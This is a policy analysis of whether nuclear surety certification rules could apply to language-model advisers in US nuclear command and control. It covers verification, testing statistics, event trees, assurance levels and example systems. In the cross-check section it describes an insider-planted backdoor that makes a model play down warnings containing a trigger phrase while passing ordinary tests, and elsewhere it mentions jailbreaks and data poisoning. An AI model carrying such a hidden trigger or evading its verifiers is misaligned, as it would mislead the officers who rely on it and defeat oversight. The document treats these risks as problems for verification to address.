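The public surety rules leave out most AI advisers, but an assessor can still apply the requirements to a language-model adviser to see what surety-grade treatment would involve. The adviser can meet many of the requirements about configuration and human approval, sometimes in an adapted form, but not those that depend on someone reading the software and understanding what it will do. Testing can't make up for this, because it would take millions of realistic crises to show that a model fails as rarely as a warhead.

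Most of the technical requirements come from Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's rules for weapon software. The table applies them to an agent that answers staff questions during a crisis.

| Requirement | Can the agent meet it? | Adapted form |
|---|---|---|
| Source code that reviewers can audit | No | Audit the ordinary software around the model |
| Full review of commercial software | No | Test the model and record what the supplier won't disclose |
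| No self-modifying code | Yes, with memory and code-writing switched off | None needed |
| Single-purpose components | No | Give exact tasks to small separate programs |
| Only the certified configuration in use | Yes, on government computers | None needed |
| Return to a safe state after a fault | Partly | Show the original reports when a check fails |
| Two distinct human affirmations | Yes, but they prove little | Two officers trace the claim to its sources separately |
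| Withdrawal by a single action | Partly | One action retracts an assessment and alerts everyone who received it |

### Reading the software

Verifiers must examine the source code of weapon software. All of the code should be "intelligible and easily audited", even if another program generated it. Verifiers can also use design documents, but they can't base their judgement on those alone.

The program that runs a language model is ordinary software, and reviewers can audit it. But the model's answers depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights would need review even if a developer called them data, because the Department of the Air Force counts parameters, configuration files and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. The agent's written instructions would count as software for the same reason.

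In weapon software, a reviewer can trace a safety requirement from the specification to the function that implements it. This isn't possible with a large model, because no particular weight implements a requirement such as "never count one data feed twice", and nobody can predict the model's answers by reading its weights. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees civil nuclear sites, lists this lack of traceability among the problems with AI in its field. Lin (2025) argues more generally that some risks of using AI in the nuclear enterprise are inherent in machine learning, in which case better documentation from the supplier won't remove them.

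The rule on commercial software is just as hard to satisfy. A developer can't use a commercial or open-source product unless the source code is available and the developer has reviewed it fully. A closed model fails because the laboratory keeps the weights secret. Downloadable weights don't solve the problem, because a developer can have them without understanding them. A contract could require the laboratory to hand over its training code and records, which would help reviewers find suspicious data but wouldn't show what the model had learned.

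The rule on single-purpose components covers the lowest-level software that starts or passes on a critical signal. A language model is general-purpose, but developers can still apply the principle by moving tasks that need exact answers into separate programs. For example, a small program could count the independent sensors behind a report, and the model could display the count but not change it. Reviewers could audit every line of that program, and its count would stop the model from presenting one faulty feed as two sensors.

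### Freezing the configuration

Weapon software must not be able to change its own instructions or those of another application. A model with frozen weights meets this requirement. An agent that saves notes for later or edits its own prompt arguably doesn't, since its configuration counts as software. An agent that writes and runs small programs to analyse data is harder to classify, but nobody will have reviewed those programs before they run. Administrators can switch these features off, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

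Units may use only the certified configuration. Verifiers can confirm this with a bit-for-bit comparison, which must cover the model's weights, the prompt and the list of tools the agent can use. Checking the weights is easy if they are stored on government computers, but if the agent calls a model on the laboratory's servers, staff have to trust the laboratory not to change it. The comparison can't cover the reports that arrive during a crisis, so even an unchanged agent will receive inputs that no one has tested.

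A related rule bans random execution in software that cancels a critical signal or makes a weapon safe. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can turn off this randomness and keep the hardware setup constant so that the same question gets the same answer, which makes faults easier to reproduce. But the answer may still change when an officer rewords the question.

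### Faults, approval and withdrawal

When weapon software detects an unrecoverable fault that affects a critical signal, it must stop all critical signals and return to a known safe state. For a weapon, "safe" means that the last step in the firing sequence will not cause a nuclear detonation. An adviser has no equivalent safe state, because its silence could also do harm during a real attack. A reasonable substitute is a screen that shows the original sensor reports and a notice that the adviser is unavailable.

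Detecting the fault is harder. The Department of the Air Force suggests a small device that monitors the main processor for a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates the critical functions if the message stops. A similar device would detect that an agent had crashed, but not that it had misreported an attack, because the agent would still be sending the message. Another small program could reject any answer that cites a report missing from the database, which would catch invented reports but not real ones that the agent had misread.

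The two human affirmations guard against accidents but not against false beliefs, and a single operator can give both. For advice, two officers would have to trace the claim to its sources separately. The Air Force also discourages designs in which a person must act to *stop* a critical signal, such as a system that pre-arms a weapon unless someone flips a switch. By the same logic, an agent's assessment shouldn't go up to the next headquarters unless a person sends it, a condition developers can easily meet.

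A belief is harder to withdraw with a single action than a weapon is. A button could remove an assessment from every screen and alert its recipients if the system had logged who they were, but it couldn't undo a phone call the commander had already made based on that assessment.

### Who checks the software

The Air Force Safety Center can require three types of verification for weapon software:

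| Type | What the verifiers must show | Who does the work | Can a language-model adviser undergo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check analysis | The software does what it should and nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, even if someone has sabotaged it | An independent organisation | Not as written |
| Technical evaluation | The software does what it should | An independent organisation | The functional tests, but not the code review |
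| Regression testing | A change hasn't disturbed the critical signals | Usually the developer | Yes, after every update |

The cross-check is the strictest requirement, and the Air Force generally requires it for software that can start or alter a critical signal. Verifiers must consider whether someone planted a fault. Suppose an insider had trained a model to play down any warning that contained a certain phrase. The model could pass every ordinary test, so verifiers would have to guess the phrase or find its traces in the weights. If they found nothing, they still couldn't show that no such behaviour existed.

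The verifiers for both the cross-check and the technical evaluation must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. Each kind of independence presents different difficulties when the model comes from a private laboratory.

*Managerial independence* means that the verifiers can't belong to the same company as the developer, which excludes the laboratory's own safety team. If both are government offices, they can share a manager only at the level of a major command's head or an agency's director. A developer must also wait at least three years before hiring a former verifier onto the same programme. AI experts often move between laboratories and testing groups, so this restriction could shrink the pool of willing verifiers.

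The Air Force requires documents showing financial independence but doesn't define the term. The government would presumably have to pay the verifiers directly, so that the laboratory couldn't cut their budget. A testing company that earns most of its income from the laboratory would be a doubtful choice.

*Technical independence* is the hardest to achieve. Verifiers must obtain their own tools, rebuild the software and compare the result with what the developer delivered. Rebuilding a language model would mean training it again, which would require the laboratory's data and an enormous amount of computing. Even then, the weights would probably differ, because training involves chance. Verifiers can still confirm that the delivered file is the one they tested, which would show that nobody had swapped the model but not what had gone into it.

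Verifiers must also keep their test methods secret from the developer, and their fault reports shouldn't reveal how they found a problem. This rule suits language models well, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see every test. Secret testing therefore also requires a copy of the model on government computers.

Another Air Force safeguard makes full review harder. To prevent sabotage, developers must take precautions when they acquire the tools that turn source code into machine code. One option is a "blind buy", in which the supplier doesn't know the purchase is for nuclear weapons. A government could buy an ordinary copy of a model this way, but asking for the laboratory's training records as well would raise suspicion.

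Civil nuclear researchers are already adapting verification methods. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured framework for evaluating language models in nuclear power. An assessor could borrow from it, but advice about an adversary's leaders would be harder to check because nobody has a reliable simulator of them. Engineers at a power station can often check an answer against known physics or a simulator.

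### Deviations

A weapon programme that can't meet a requirement, or might not be able to, should seek a formal exception called a deviation. Under the Department of the Air Force's certification instruction, the programme manager assesses the risk from its likelihood and consequences, decides how to reduce it, and gets the responsible authority to accept the remaining risk. Officials can attach restrictions, which then appear on the master list of certified items.

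A language-model adviser could go through this process, but it would need deviations from the most basic requirements. The manager would also have to assess the likelihood of failure, which auditing would normally help to establish. Writing that the "likelihood is unknown" would at least be honest, and people could later identify the official who accepted the risk. But a certificate based mainly on deviations would reassure people more than it should.

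### New models every few months

Language models change much faster than nuclear certification allows for. Payne and Touchent both published in 2026, but Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Touchent tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Department of the Air Force forbids continuous delivery, in which frequent updates are released after automated tests, for nuclear-critical software. Such updates would bypass the independent verifiers. If verification took a year and the laboratory released a new model every four months, the certified version would be three models behind when it entered service.

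An old model may still be a good one, since staff have had time to learn its faults. But correcting even a known fault could restart certification. The Department of Defense requires recertification after any significant modification, meaning one that could degrade nuclear surety. A developer can often show that a change to ordinary software affects only one function, but retraining a model or editing its prompt may change its answer to any question. Each retrained version and each prompt edit should therefore count as a significant modification.

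Less critical software that only receives data from the critical software may change more often, but its first release still needs certification. The critical software must also send status data automatically, never in response to a request. An agent that queries missile software would break this condition. Engineers could avoid this by having the critical software send its data to a separate database, which the agent could search freely.

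This arrangement protects the missile software from the agent, but it doesn't protect the staff from bad advice. Regression tests check the connections to critical software, so an updated agent could pass all of them and still give worse advice than before. The developer would have to add tests of the advice. The Safety Center can also require further verification when many small changes have accumulated, and an assessor could apply the same rule to changes in prompts and data sources.

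### Certifying the people

Operational certification covers the unit that uses the equipment. The Department of the Air Force requires each unit to complete mission training and nuclear surety training, certify its people as reliable, and earn a "Ready" rating in an initial inspection. The equipment's certification is complete once the first unit succeeds, but every later unit needs its own inspection.

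A headquarters that uses an AI adviser could meet most of these requirements. The Department of Defense says its personnel reliability screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of records and qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors then watch for signs that someone has become unreliable. The programme is meant for people who work with nuclear weapons and components, so it may not cover an administrator who edits the adviser's prompt. It would be sensible to include that administrator, because they could change the advice that every officer receives.

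The model can't pass the same screening. An interviewer could ask it about its loyalties, but a reassuring answer would be poor evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. Continuous evaluation can still apply. Staff could report every wrong answer, much as Air Force units report deficiencies in certified equipment, and a commander could suspend use of the model while specialists investigated.

An agent also should not count as one of the two people required by the two-person rule, each of whom must be able to detect an incorrect procedure. The rule suggests a demanding standard for the humans too. Officers should know enough to tell when the agent is wrong, just as the Department of Defense expects someone watching a colleague handle a nuclear weapon to know enough to detect a mistake.

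The armed services must inspect nuclear units at least every 24 months unless they obtain a waiver. If the model changes every four months, a unit could use six versions between inspections. Inspectors would need to return after each change and measure how staff rely on the new version.

### What testing would have to show

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers need about 4.7 million trials.

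The numerical criteria for nuclear weapons show how demanding surety requirements can be. The warhead limits come from the Department of Defense's safety manual, and the others come from the Department of the Air Force's hardware criteria (2023), which a newer edition may have changed.

| Event | Limit | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead detonates prematurely before launch, in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion per lifetime | 3 billion |
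| Warhead detonates prematurely before launch, in an accident | 1 in 1 million per accident | 3 million |
| Ground-based missile launches inadvertently on its programmed course | 1 in 1 trillion per missile lifetime | 3 trillion |
| Missile engine ignites accidentally | 1 in 10 million per missile lifetime | 30 million |
| Aircraft inadvertently drops a weapon from an unlocked rack | 1 in 1,000 per unlocking | 3,000 |
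| Missile wrongly signals that its navigation is valid | 1 in 1,000 per missile | 3,000 |

Engineers calculate the small probabilities from the design, because nobody has tested a billion warheads over a lifetime of storage. The Safety Center reviews those calculations, models and simulations before anyone makes the parts. The Department of the Air Force also requires that no single component failure can arm or launch a weapon, so the design must combine several barriers. If two independent barriers each fail one time in 1,000, both fail one time in a million. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figure with roughly 3,000 trials of each barrier instead of three million trials of the two barriers together.

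This method works because engineers can test a switch by itself and understand how it fails in a fire, but they can't divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Using a second copy of the model as a check helps little because both copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Why crises don't supply the trials

Real crises are far too rare to serve as trials. At the rate NORAD held threat conferences around 1980, three million trials would have taken about 30,000 years, even if every conference had counted as one.

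Computers could run three million invented crises in days, but people would have to mark the answers. At ten minutes each, marking would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. Testers could use another AI model as the marker, but any mistake that both models make would go uncounted.

The trials must also be independent and representative. If testers write 100 crises and reword each one 1,000 times, they have 100,000 runs but perhaps only 100 different cases. If no failures occur, 100 cases support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. The most dangerous crisis may be one that no test writer has imagined. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that testing may miss such edge cases when an AI model is poorly behaved.

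Testers would also need to agree on what counts as a failure. For a warhead, an unintended nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is a failure. Advice has no such threshold, and testers couldn't define one by how a crisis ends, since good advice can still precede a war. They would have to decide whether to measure the failure rate per answer or per crisis. A model that fails once in a million answers would fail in about one crisis in 5,000 if staff asked it 200 questions each time.

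Some failures are easy to define, such as miscounting sensors, inventing a report or omitting a report that contradicts the rest. Testing the adviser on a few thousand varied cases could support a limit of one in 1,000 for these failures, the same limit as for a missile's navigation signal. The result would be useful, as long as nobody presented it as a failure rate for the advice as a whole.

### Putting a number on the whole chain

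In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year, whatever mix of AI, older software and people they use. The idea comes from civil nuclear regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

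Analysts estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows it past each safeguard. Suppose an agent invents threat data once a year. Automatic checks miss it one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and leaders order a launch because of it one time in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of one in 10 million per year, which is the proposed limit. Now suppose officers trust anything that has passed the automatic checks and miss half of the invented data that reaches them. The risk rises to one in 200,000 per year, 50 times the limit.

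The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Exercises could provide a rough figure for the officers, but nobody can measure how often leaders would launch on false data. A new model also lacks the years of operating records that reactor engineers have for pumps and valves. Saltini and Pan accept that quantifying the risk may be impossible and that even one in 10 million may be too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

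An event tree is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating total risk. In this example, it shows that a better automatic check could bring no safety benefit if it led officers to stop checking for themselves.

### Certifying the surroundings instead

An assessor could leave the model uncertified and certify what surrounds it. The Air Force already does something similar when it uses certified software to check data from uncertified missile planning programs. The Department of the Air Force's navigation rules offer another precedent. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that work on different principles, such as inertial sensors and radar, the sources themselves may not need a technical evaluation, but the software that combines them would most likely need the full cross-check. For an adviser, this suggests certifying whatever combines the evidence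 and not leaving that job to the language model.

| Part | What to certify | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Every report carries a protected record of its original sensor | Forged reports and double counting | A true report that the agent misreads |
| Permissions | The agent can read only approved data and can't alter any of it | Tampering, and new connections that nobody approved | A false answer based on approved data |
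| Display | Original reports appear beside the agent's answer | Invented or misquoted evidence, if someone looks | A missing option or a misleading emphasis |
| Logs | The system records every question, answer and recipient | Patterns of error, after the event | An error that matters within minutes |
| Fallback | Staff can work without the agent | Crashes and lost connections | An error that nobody notices |

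All of these parts are ordinary software or procedures, so verifiers could audit most of them under the existing rules. The parts could also keep their certificates when the model changed, as long as the connections stayed the same. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives monitors a similar role in limiting what an AI system does. Lin recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight. For instance, a separate model could search the logs for answers that omitted contrary evidence.

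The arrangement works best for facts that staff can trace. In the double-counted feed example, a certified counter would show "one sensor" however the agent worded its summary, so the officer would have a reason to doubt the claim of two.

Errors of interpretation would pass these checks. Suppose an agent reads accurate reports of troop movements and concludes that an opponent is preparing to attack, when the opponent is actually afraid of being attacked. Every source is genuine, the agent stays within its permissions, the display shows the right reports, and the log is complete and accurate. If the agent repeats this interpretation in small ways over three days, officers may come to accept it even if no single answer looks wrong. Shanahan fears that AI throughout the nuclear enterprise will create this kind of false confidence in the information leaders receive.

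A certificate could add to that confidence, as a sentence about testing did in the nine-country experiment. If officers hear that an agent runs on a "nuclear-certified system", many will assume that the certificate covers its conclusions. The screen should therefore label the agent's interpretation as uncertified, next to the certified sensor count.

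## Choosing the level of assurance for a given system

An assessor can choose between four levels of assurance for an AI adviser: the Pentagon's ordinary AI testing, added rules for systems near NC3, an adapted form of surety-grade treatment, or exclusion from a particular task. Surety-grade treatment is easiest to justify for the few systems whose output can reach a nuclear decision before anyone has time to check it. A lower level is enough for most other tools.

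### Ordinary military AI testing

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 sets the baseline by creating a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing AI models across the department. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, but Congress did not define that risk or set minimum scores.

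The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. That threshold could miss the systems that matter most for nuclear command and control. It would exclude an agent that drafts strike options for 40 planners at STRATCOM but include a chatbot that helps thousands of staff write emails. Basumallik and colleagues urge Congress to ask how the department will assess powerful systems with few users.

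The act's security provisions are broader. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address threats such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Section 1513 adds security requirements for the AI the department buys. These rules would help protect a nuclear adviser from tampering, but a model that hasn't been tampered with can still make errors such as counting one data feed twice.

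In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed faster deployment of AI in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The goal of its section 1512, which is unrelated to section 1512 of the earlier act, is to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include security tests, a register of model versions and continuous monitoring. It would cover a general model on a shared classified network, though not an agent built only for nuclear planning, because a shared platform must serve many parts of the department. Any nuclear planner with access to the general model could start asking it about strike options a month after its release.

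Section 1513 of the same proposal is more useful to an assessor. It would give the department a year to write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including planning and target development. The rules would sort systems by factors such as mission, human involvement and consequences, and match testing and training to the risk. The proposal would therefore regulate AI's influence on decisions, which the public surety rules don't. But it also calls for ways to field systems rapidly after a model changes, so its drafters clearly didn't intend a process as slow as nuclear certification. An assessor should check whether both sections are in the final act.

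Pentagon leaders favour this level because it is fast. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum ordered procurement changes to get the newest models from several companies quickly.

The main objection is that a general test is weak evidence of how a system will perform in nuclear work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February roundtable of more than 60 people from the AI and nuclear communities. Several participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult. The federation warns Congress and the executive branch not to assume that general AI assurance will carry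 over to nuclear work, where the reliability standard is likely to be much higher.

### Added rules for systems near NC3

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a testing regime for nuclear-related AI. Testers would examine each use separately, looking at false alarms, manipulation by an adversary, changes in performance over time, and how well people and the AI work together in realistic conditions. Agencies would also create "firebreaks", so that a tool approved for support work could not move into riskier work without new testing, review and policy approval. For example, a firebreak would stop a maintenance agent from gradually becoming a crisis adviser as it gained access to more databases. The federation offers these ideas for discussion and doesn't claim that the participants endorsed them.

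A policy fellow worked out who would do the job in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, would write a common framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply it. They would measure three things:

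- how often a model invents facts when working with data like the data it would see in use
- how far operators rely on it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators cope when testers attack the system

DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in nuclear modernisation. The plan is concrete, but STRATCOM would help write the rules, help apply them and then use the tools that pass. Under nuclear surety, verifiers can't be that close to a programme.

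Participants in an earlier workshop asked whether AI is the right solution at all. They knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to use AI in NC3, or for comparing them with other ways to get the same benefit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The federation recommends making that comparison before adopting a tool. For example, a change in doctrine might give a president more time than faster software would.

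European proposals rely on thresholds. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, suggests that the European Union commission research to set them. The research would consider together the model's weaknesses, its role in or around NC3, and the human control and backup systems around it. Her central principle is that an AI failure "should never result in catastrophic consequences". Taken literally, this is stricter than nuclear surety, which accepts a tiny chance of disaster. A more workable version would require that no single AI failure be enough to cause a catastrophe, similar to the Air Force's rule that no single faulty component can launch a weapon.

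*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, proposes tiered safety and security standards for AI across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons. Regulators would set higher standards for riskier uses, as the EU's AI Act does for civilian products. National reviews of nuclear fail-safes, such as the one the United States began in 2022, would also cover failures of AI models. Su and colleagues expect much of this to happen inside governments, so outsiders may never learn which tier a system is in.

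The Institute for Security and Technology's primer mostly describes existing practice. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. If that preference became a requirement, it would allow most rule-based software and exclude today's language models.

In November 2026 *Arms Control Today* published two articles on the subject, one about making human control operational and one about mitigating the risks of AI in nuclear operations. Its publisher, the Arms Control Association, is also a partner in the project described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. That project will produce a menu of specific options, which would help because most of these proposals list what to test without specifying what result would be good enough. Programme managers can also ignore all the proposals until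 a law or directive adopts one.

### Surety-grade treatment in adapted form

Under adapted surety-grade treatment, independent specialists would certify the data records, permissions, displays and logs around the model. They would also test the model with methods kept secret from its developer, and inspect the unit that used it. A named official would have to approve an exception for each requirement the model couldn't meet. The main difference from added rules is that staff could not use the system in real operations without a certificate, which neither its developer nor its users could issue.

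Published proposals include parts of such a regime. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and for regular reports by military officials on AI in nuclear operations. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that screening of people who work with nuclear weapons will have to expand as AI spreads into command and control. Shanahan is the most cautious, writing that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations.

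He also points out that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis. This is a reason to be cautious about AI advisers, and equally to doubt any certificate based on simulated crises.

### Exclusion

Exclusion usually means banning AI from specific tasks, not from the whole network. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) would forbid using AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or for adaptive targeting once a nuclear war has begun. He would allow AI in early warning if it stayed physically disconnected from launch authority.

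A ban doesn't require anyone to estimate failure rates or test how officers respond to AI advice. It also avoids the risk that a tool works well for a year and then fails in a crisis. But Su and colleagues consider blanket bans on capabilities unlikely, because states want whatever advantage AI might bring. Kimball himself notes that STRATCOM's commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. A ban could also backfire if planners who lacked an approved tool used a general chatbot on a shared platform instead.

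Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees with Kimball that people must keep the launch decision, and expects the risks of reducing their role to outweigh the benefits. They disagree about AI's role before that decision. Kimball considers an algorithm's menu of options dangerous in itself, while Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation.

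### The argument for surety-grade treatment

The argument has four premises:

1. Bad advice could do as much harm as a faulty weapon.
2. AI advisers really can influence nuclear decisions.
3. Human review doesn't reliably catch their errors.
4. Stricter assurance would reduce the risk.

An AI adviser's error could do as much harm as a weapons accident, and perhaps more, because an accident would usually involve one warhead, whereas a misled president could launch hundreds. But the level of assurance should also reflect how likely the harm is, and people may catch an adviser's error before it leads to a strike. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the rules tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental detonation, and a mistaken strike would be 100 times as harmful. The chance of a mistaken strike should then be at most one in 100 million. If one serious error in 10,000 leads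 to a strike, the adviser's chance of making a serious error can be as high as one in 10,000. If one in ten does, that chance can be at most one in 10 million, which is ten times stricter than the limit for the warhead. Nobody has measured how often an adviser's error would lead to a strike.

There is no public record of an AI adviser changing a nuclear decision, and the evidence that one could is indirect. A false warning once nearly reached President Carter, and people in experiments often change their answers on a machine's advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Certifying advisers could reduce miscalculation, but it would not reduce arms racing, and a certified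 tool can speed up a crisis as easily as an uncertified one.

Whether human review is enough depends on the system. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet had little time and was shown a misleading label. The West Point cadets could check the AI's advice against a picture, and they rarely followed it when it was wrong. Staff with a day to check the advice against the original reports might do even better. The limits of human review are a reason to treat only some advisers strictly.

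The weakest claim is that stricter assurance would reduce the risk. Independent testers and protected data records would probably catch some errors, but nobody can audit a language model's weights. No published experiment has compared certified advisers with uncertified ones. An exercise team could run one by giving two groups of officers the same adviser and the same planted errors, with certified safeguards for only one group. If that group caught no more errors than the other, the certification would have added cost and delay without any benefit.

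Together, the premises support surety-grade treatment for AI advisers whose advice people can't check in time, using only the parts of surety that catch errors.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to requiring nuclear-grade assurance for AI advisers is that a person still decides. The best version of this objection is that a president may consult anyone, including people with no qualifications, and that if engineers could decide which sources a president sees, they would gain power over a decision that belongs to the president alone.

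However, a certificate can show the briefing officer what testers have checked without limiting what a president can ask for. The officer can still pass on an uncertified answer if it is labelled as one. The United States also treats other steps besides the final decision as important. In its report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kimball, it promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. The objection works better against exclusion, which would take away a tool that a president might want.

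Critics also point to the risk created by delay. Suppose a warning tool would cut the yearly chance of a dangerous false alarm from 2% to 1%. A year spent on certification gives up one percentage point of risk reduction. If the tool then serves for five years, certification has to cut the risk by another 0.2 points a year to make up for the delay. If the developer replaces the model every four months, even a certification that eliminated the remaining risk couldn't make up for the lost year, because the total risk over four months is only about 0.33 points.

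This is a good reason not to certify each new model from scratch, but a much weaker reason not to certify the data records and displays, which can stay the same for years. Staff can also use the tool in exercises while they wait. In early 2025, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought much of the American network was too old to support AI right away, which gave officials time to write rules before delay became a serious problem. Speed also has drawbacks. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued that slow, human diplomacy can calm a nuclear crisis.

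Certification may also create false confidence. In the nine-country experiment, people relied more on an adviser when it was described as well tested. An officer who would otherwise have phoned another office might not bother if the agent is "nuclear-certified".

That problem affects every label, including "approved by the Pentagon's AI office", but the nuclear label is probably the worst. One remedy is to withdraw a unit's certificate if its officers catch fewer planted errors after certification than before, and restore it when they improve. Labelling the agent's interpretation as uncertified might also help, though there is no evidence yet that officers under pressure would heed the warning.

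The hardest objection is that influence has no clear limit. Shanahan wants a deep understanding of how AI affects every system that intersects with nuclear command, and Saltini includes intelligence platforms and conventional forces. Applying these views literally would bring thousands of tools under review. Inspectors would spend their time on software for tasks such as weather forecasting, and managers would learn to describe their products as far removed from anything nuclear.

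Regulators can avoid part of this problem by attaching rules to events that an auditor can see, such as an agent's text appearing in a briefing for STRATCOM's commander or an administrator giving an agent access to force-status data. The 2026 roundtable similarly favored specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. But some tools become relevant only when a war starts, when nobody has time for a review, so an assessor has to decide about them in advance.

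### Criteria for choosing

The scheme below is an illustration that no government uses, and its cut-offs are matters of judgement. It builds on two ideas from the proposals. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried less about outputs that people could check without time pressure, and Saltini's factors include the system's role and the safeguards around it.

| Criterion | What to ask | What calls for stricter treatment |
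|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the decision | Who handles the output before it reaches someone who makes or briefs a nuclear decision? | Nobody, or one person |
| Time to check | Can staff check the output in the time they will have? | Checking takes longer than the decision |
| Independent sources | What could contradict the output? | Nothing, or only reports based on the same data |
| Reversibility | Can people undo what follows? | A launch, a strike, or an alert the opponent can see |
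| Measured reliance | How many planted errors do staff catch? | Few, or nobody has measured |
| Exposure to an adversary | Could an opponent feed the system false data or study its weaknesses? | It reads signals or sources the opponent controls |

The first three criteria set the starting level. Ordinary testing is enough if someone always checks the output against independent evidence before it reaches nuclear staff. Added rules apply if the output regularly reaches those staff unchecked, or could affect an opponent's nuclear forces. Surety-grade treatment applies if the output can reach the president or the STRATCOM commander, and staff lack the time or the sources to check it.

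The other three criteria raise or lower the level of assurance a system needs. Excellent results in tests of whether staff catch planted errors can justify a lower level, while an exposed system or an irreversible result calls for a higher one. AI advisers should be excluded from tasks in which staff fail to catch serious errors even with certified safeguards, or in which nobody has yet tested whether they can.

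### Four systems

Applied to four invented systems, the scheme gives four different results:

| | Maintenance predictor | Missile-warning classifier | Nuclear options agent in a crisis | Conventional planning agent, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Distant | Close | Very close | Distant from the American decision, close to China's |
| Time to check | Days | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours, for many targets at once |
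| Independent sources | Inspection of the part | Radar, once the missile is in range | Planners' own list of options | Nuclear specialists, if someone asks them |
| Reversibility | High | High until someone orders a launch | Low once an order goes out | Low |
| Measured reliance | Easy to measure | Measurable in drills | Unknown | Unknown at wartime pace |
| Exposure | Low | High | Moderate | High |
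| Level | Ordinary testing | Adapted surety-grade | Exclusion for now | Added rules, with a certified target check |

**The maintenance predictor** forecasts which parts of a communications site will fail. A technician can inspect the part, and a wrong forecast usually results in an unnecessary repair. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) cites predictive maintenance as an area where AI could improve both surety and efficiency, and participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that the risk was low.

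Two assessors could still disagree about false reassurance. If the tool reports that a radio is healthy and the unit cancels its routine inspection, the unit loses its independent check on the radio. An assessor who expects budget cutters to cancel inspections for this reason would choose added rules and require a minimum number of inspections. Both assessors should raise the level of assurance if the forecasts start to appear on a commander's force-status screen.

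The missile-warning classifier identifies whether a flash of heat is a launch. It works close to the decision, operators have only minutes to check its output, and an opponent can imitate the signals it uses. But it does one narrow job, so testers can count its mistakes, and much of the surety approach suits it better than it suits a language model. Certification should cover the rates of false alarms and missed launches, the operators' access to the raw data, and the classifier's independence from the radar.

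Participants in the 2025 workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses when older, rule-based AI combined the data. An assessor who agrees would choose added rules, because radar provides a separate check before anyone has to decide. An assessor who thinks the president might order a launch after the satellite report alone would choose the higher level, because the radar check could come too late. Another reason for the higher level is that a classifier that learned from data is harder to predict than the rule-based software the participants had in mind.

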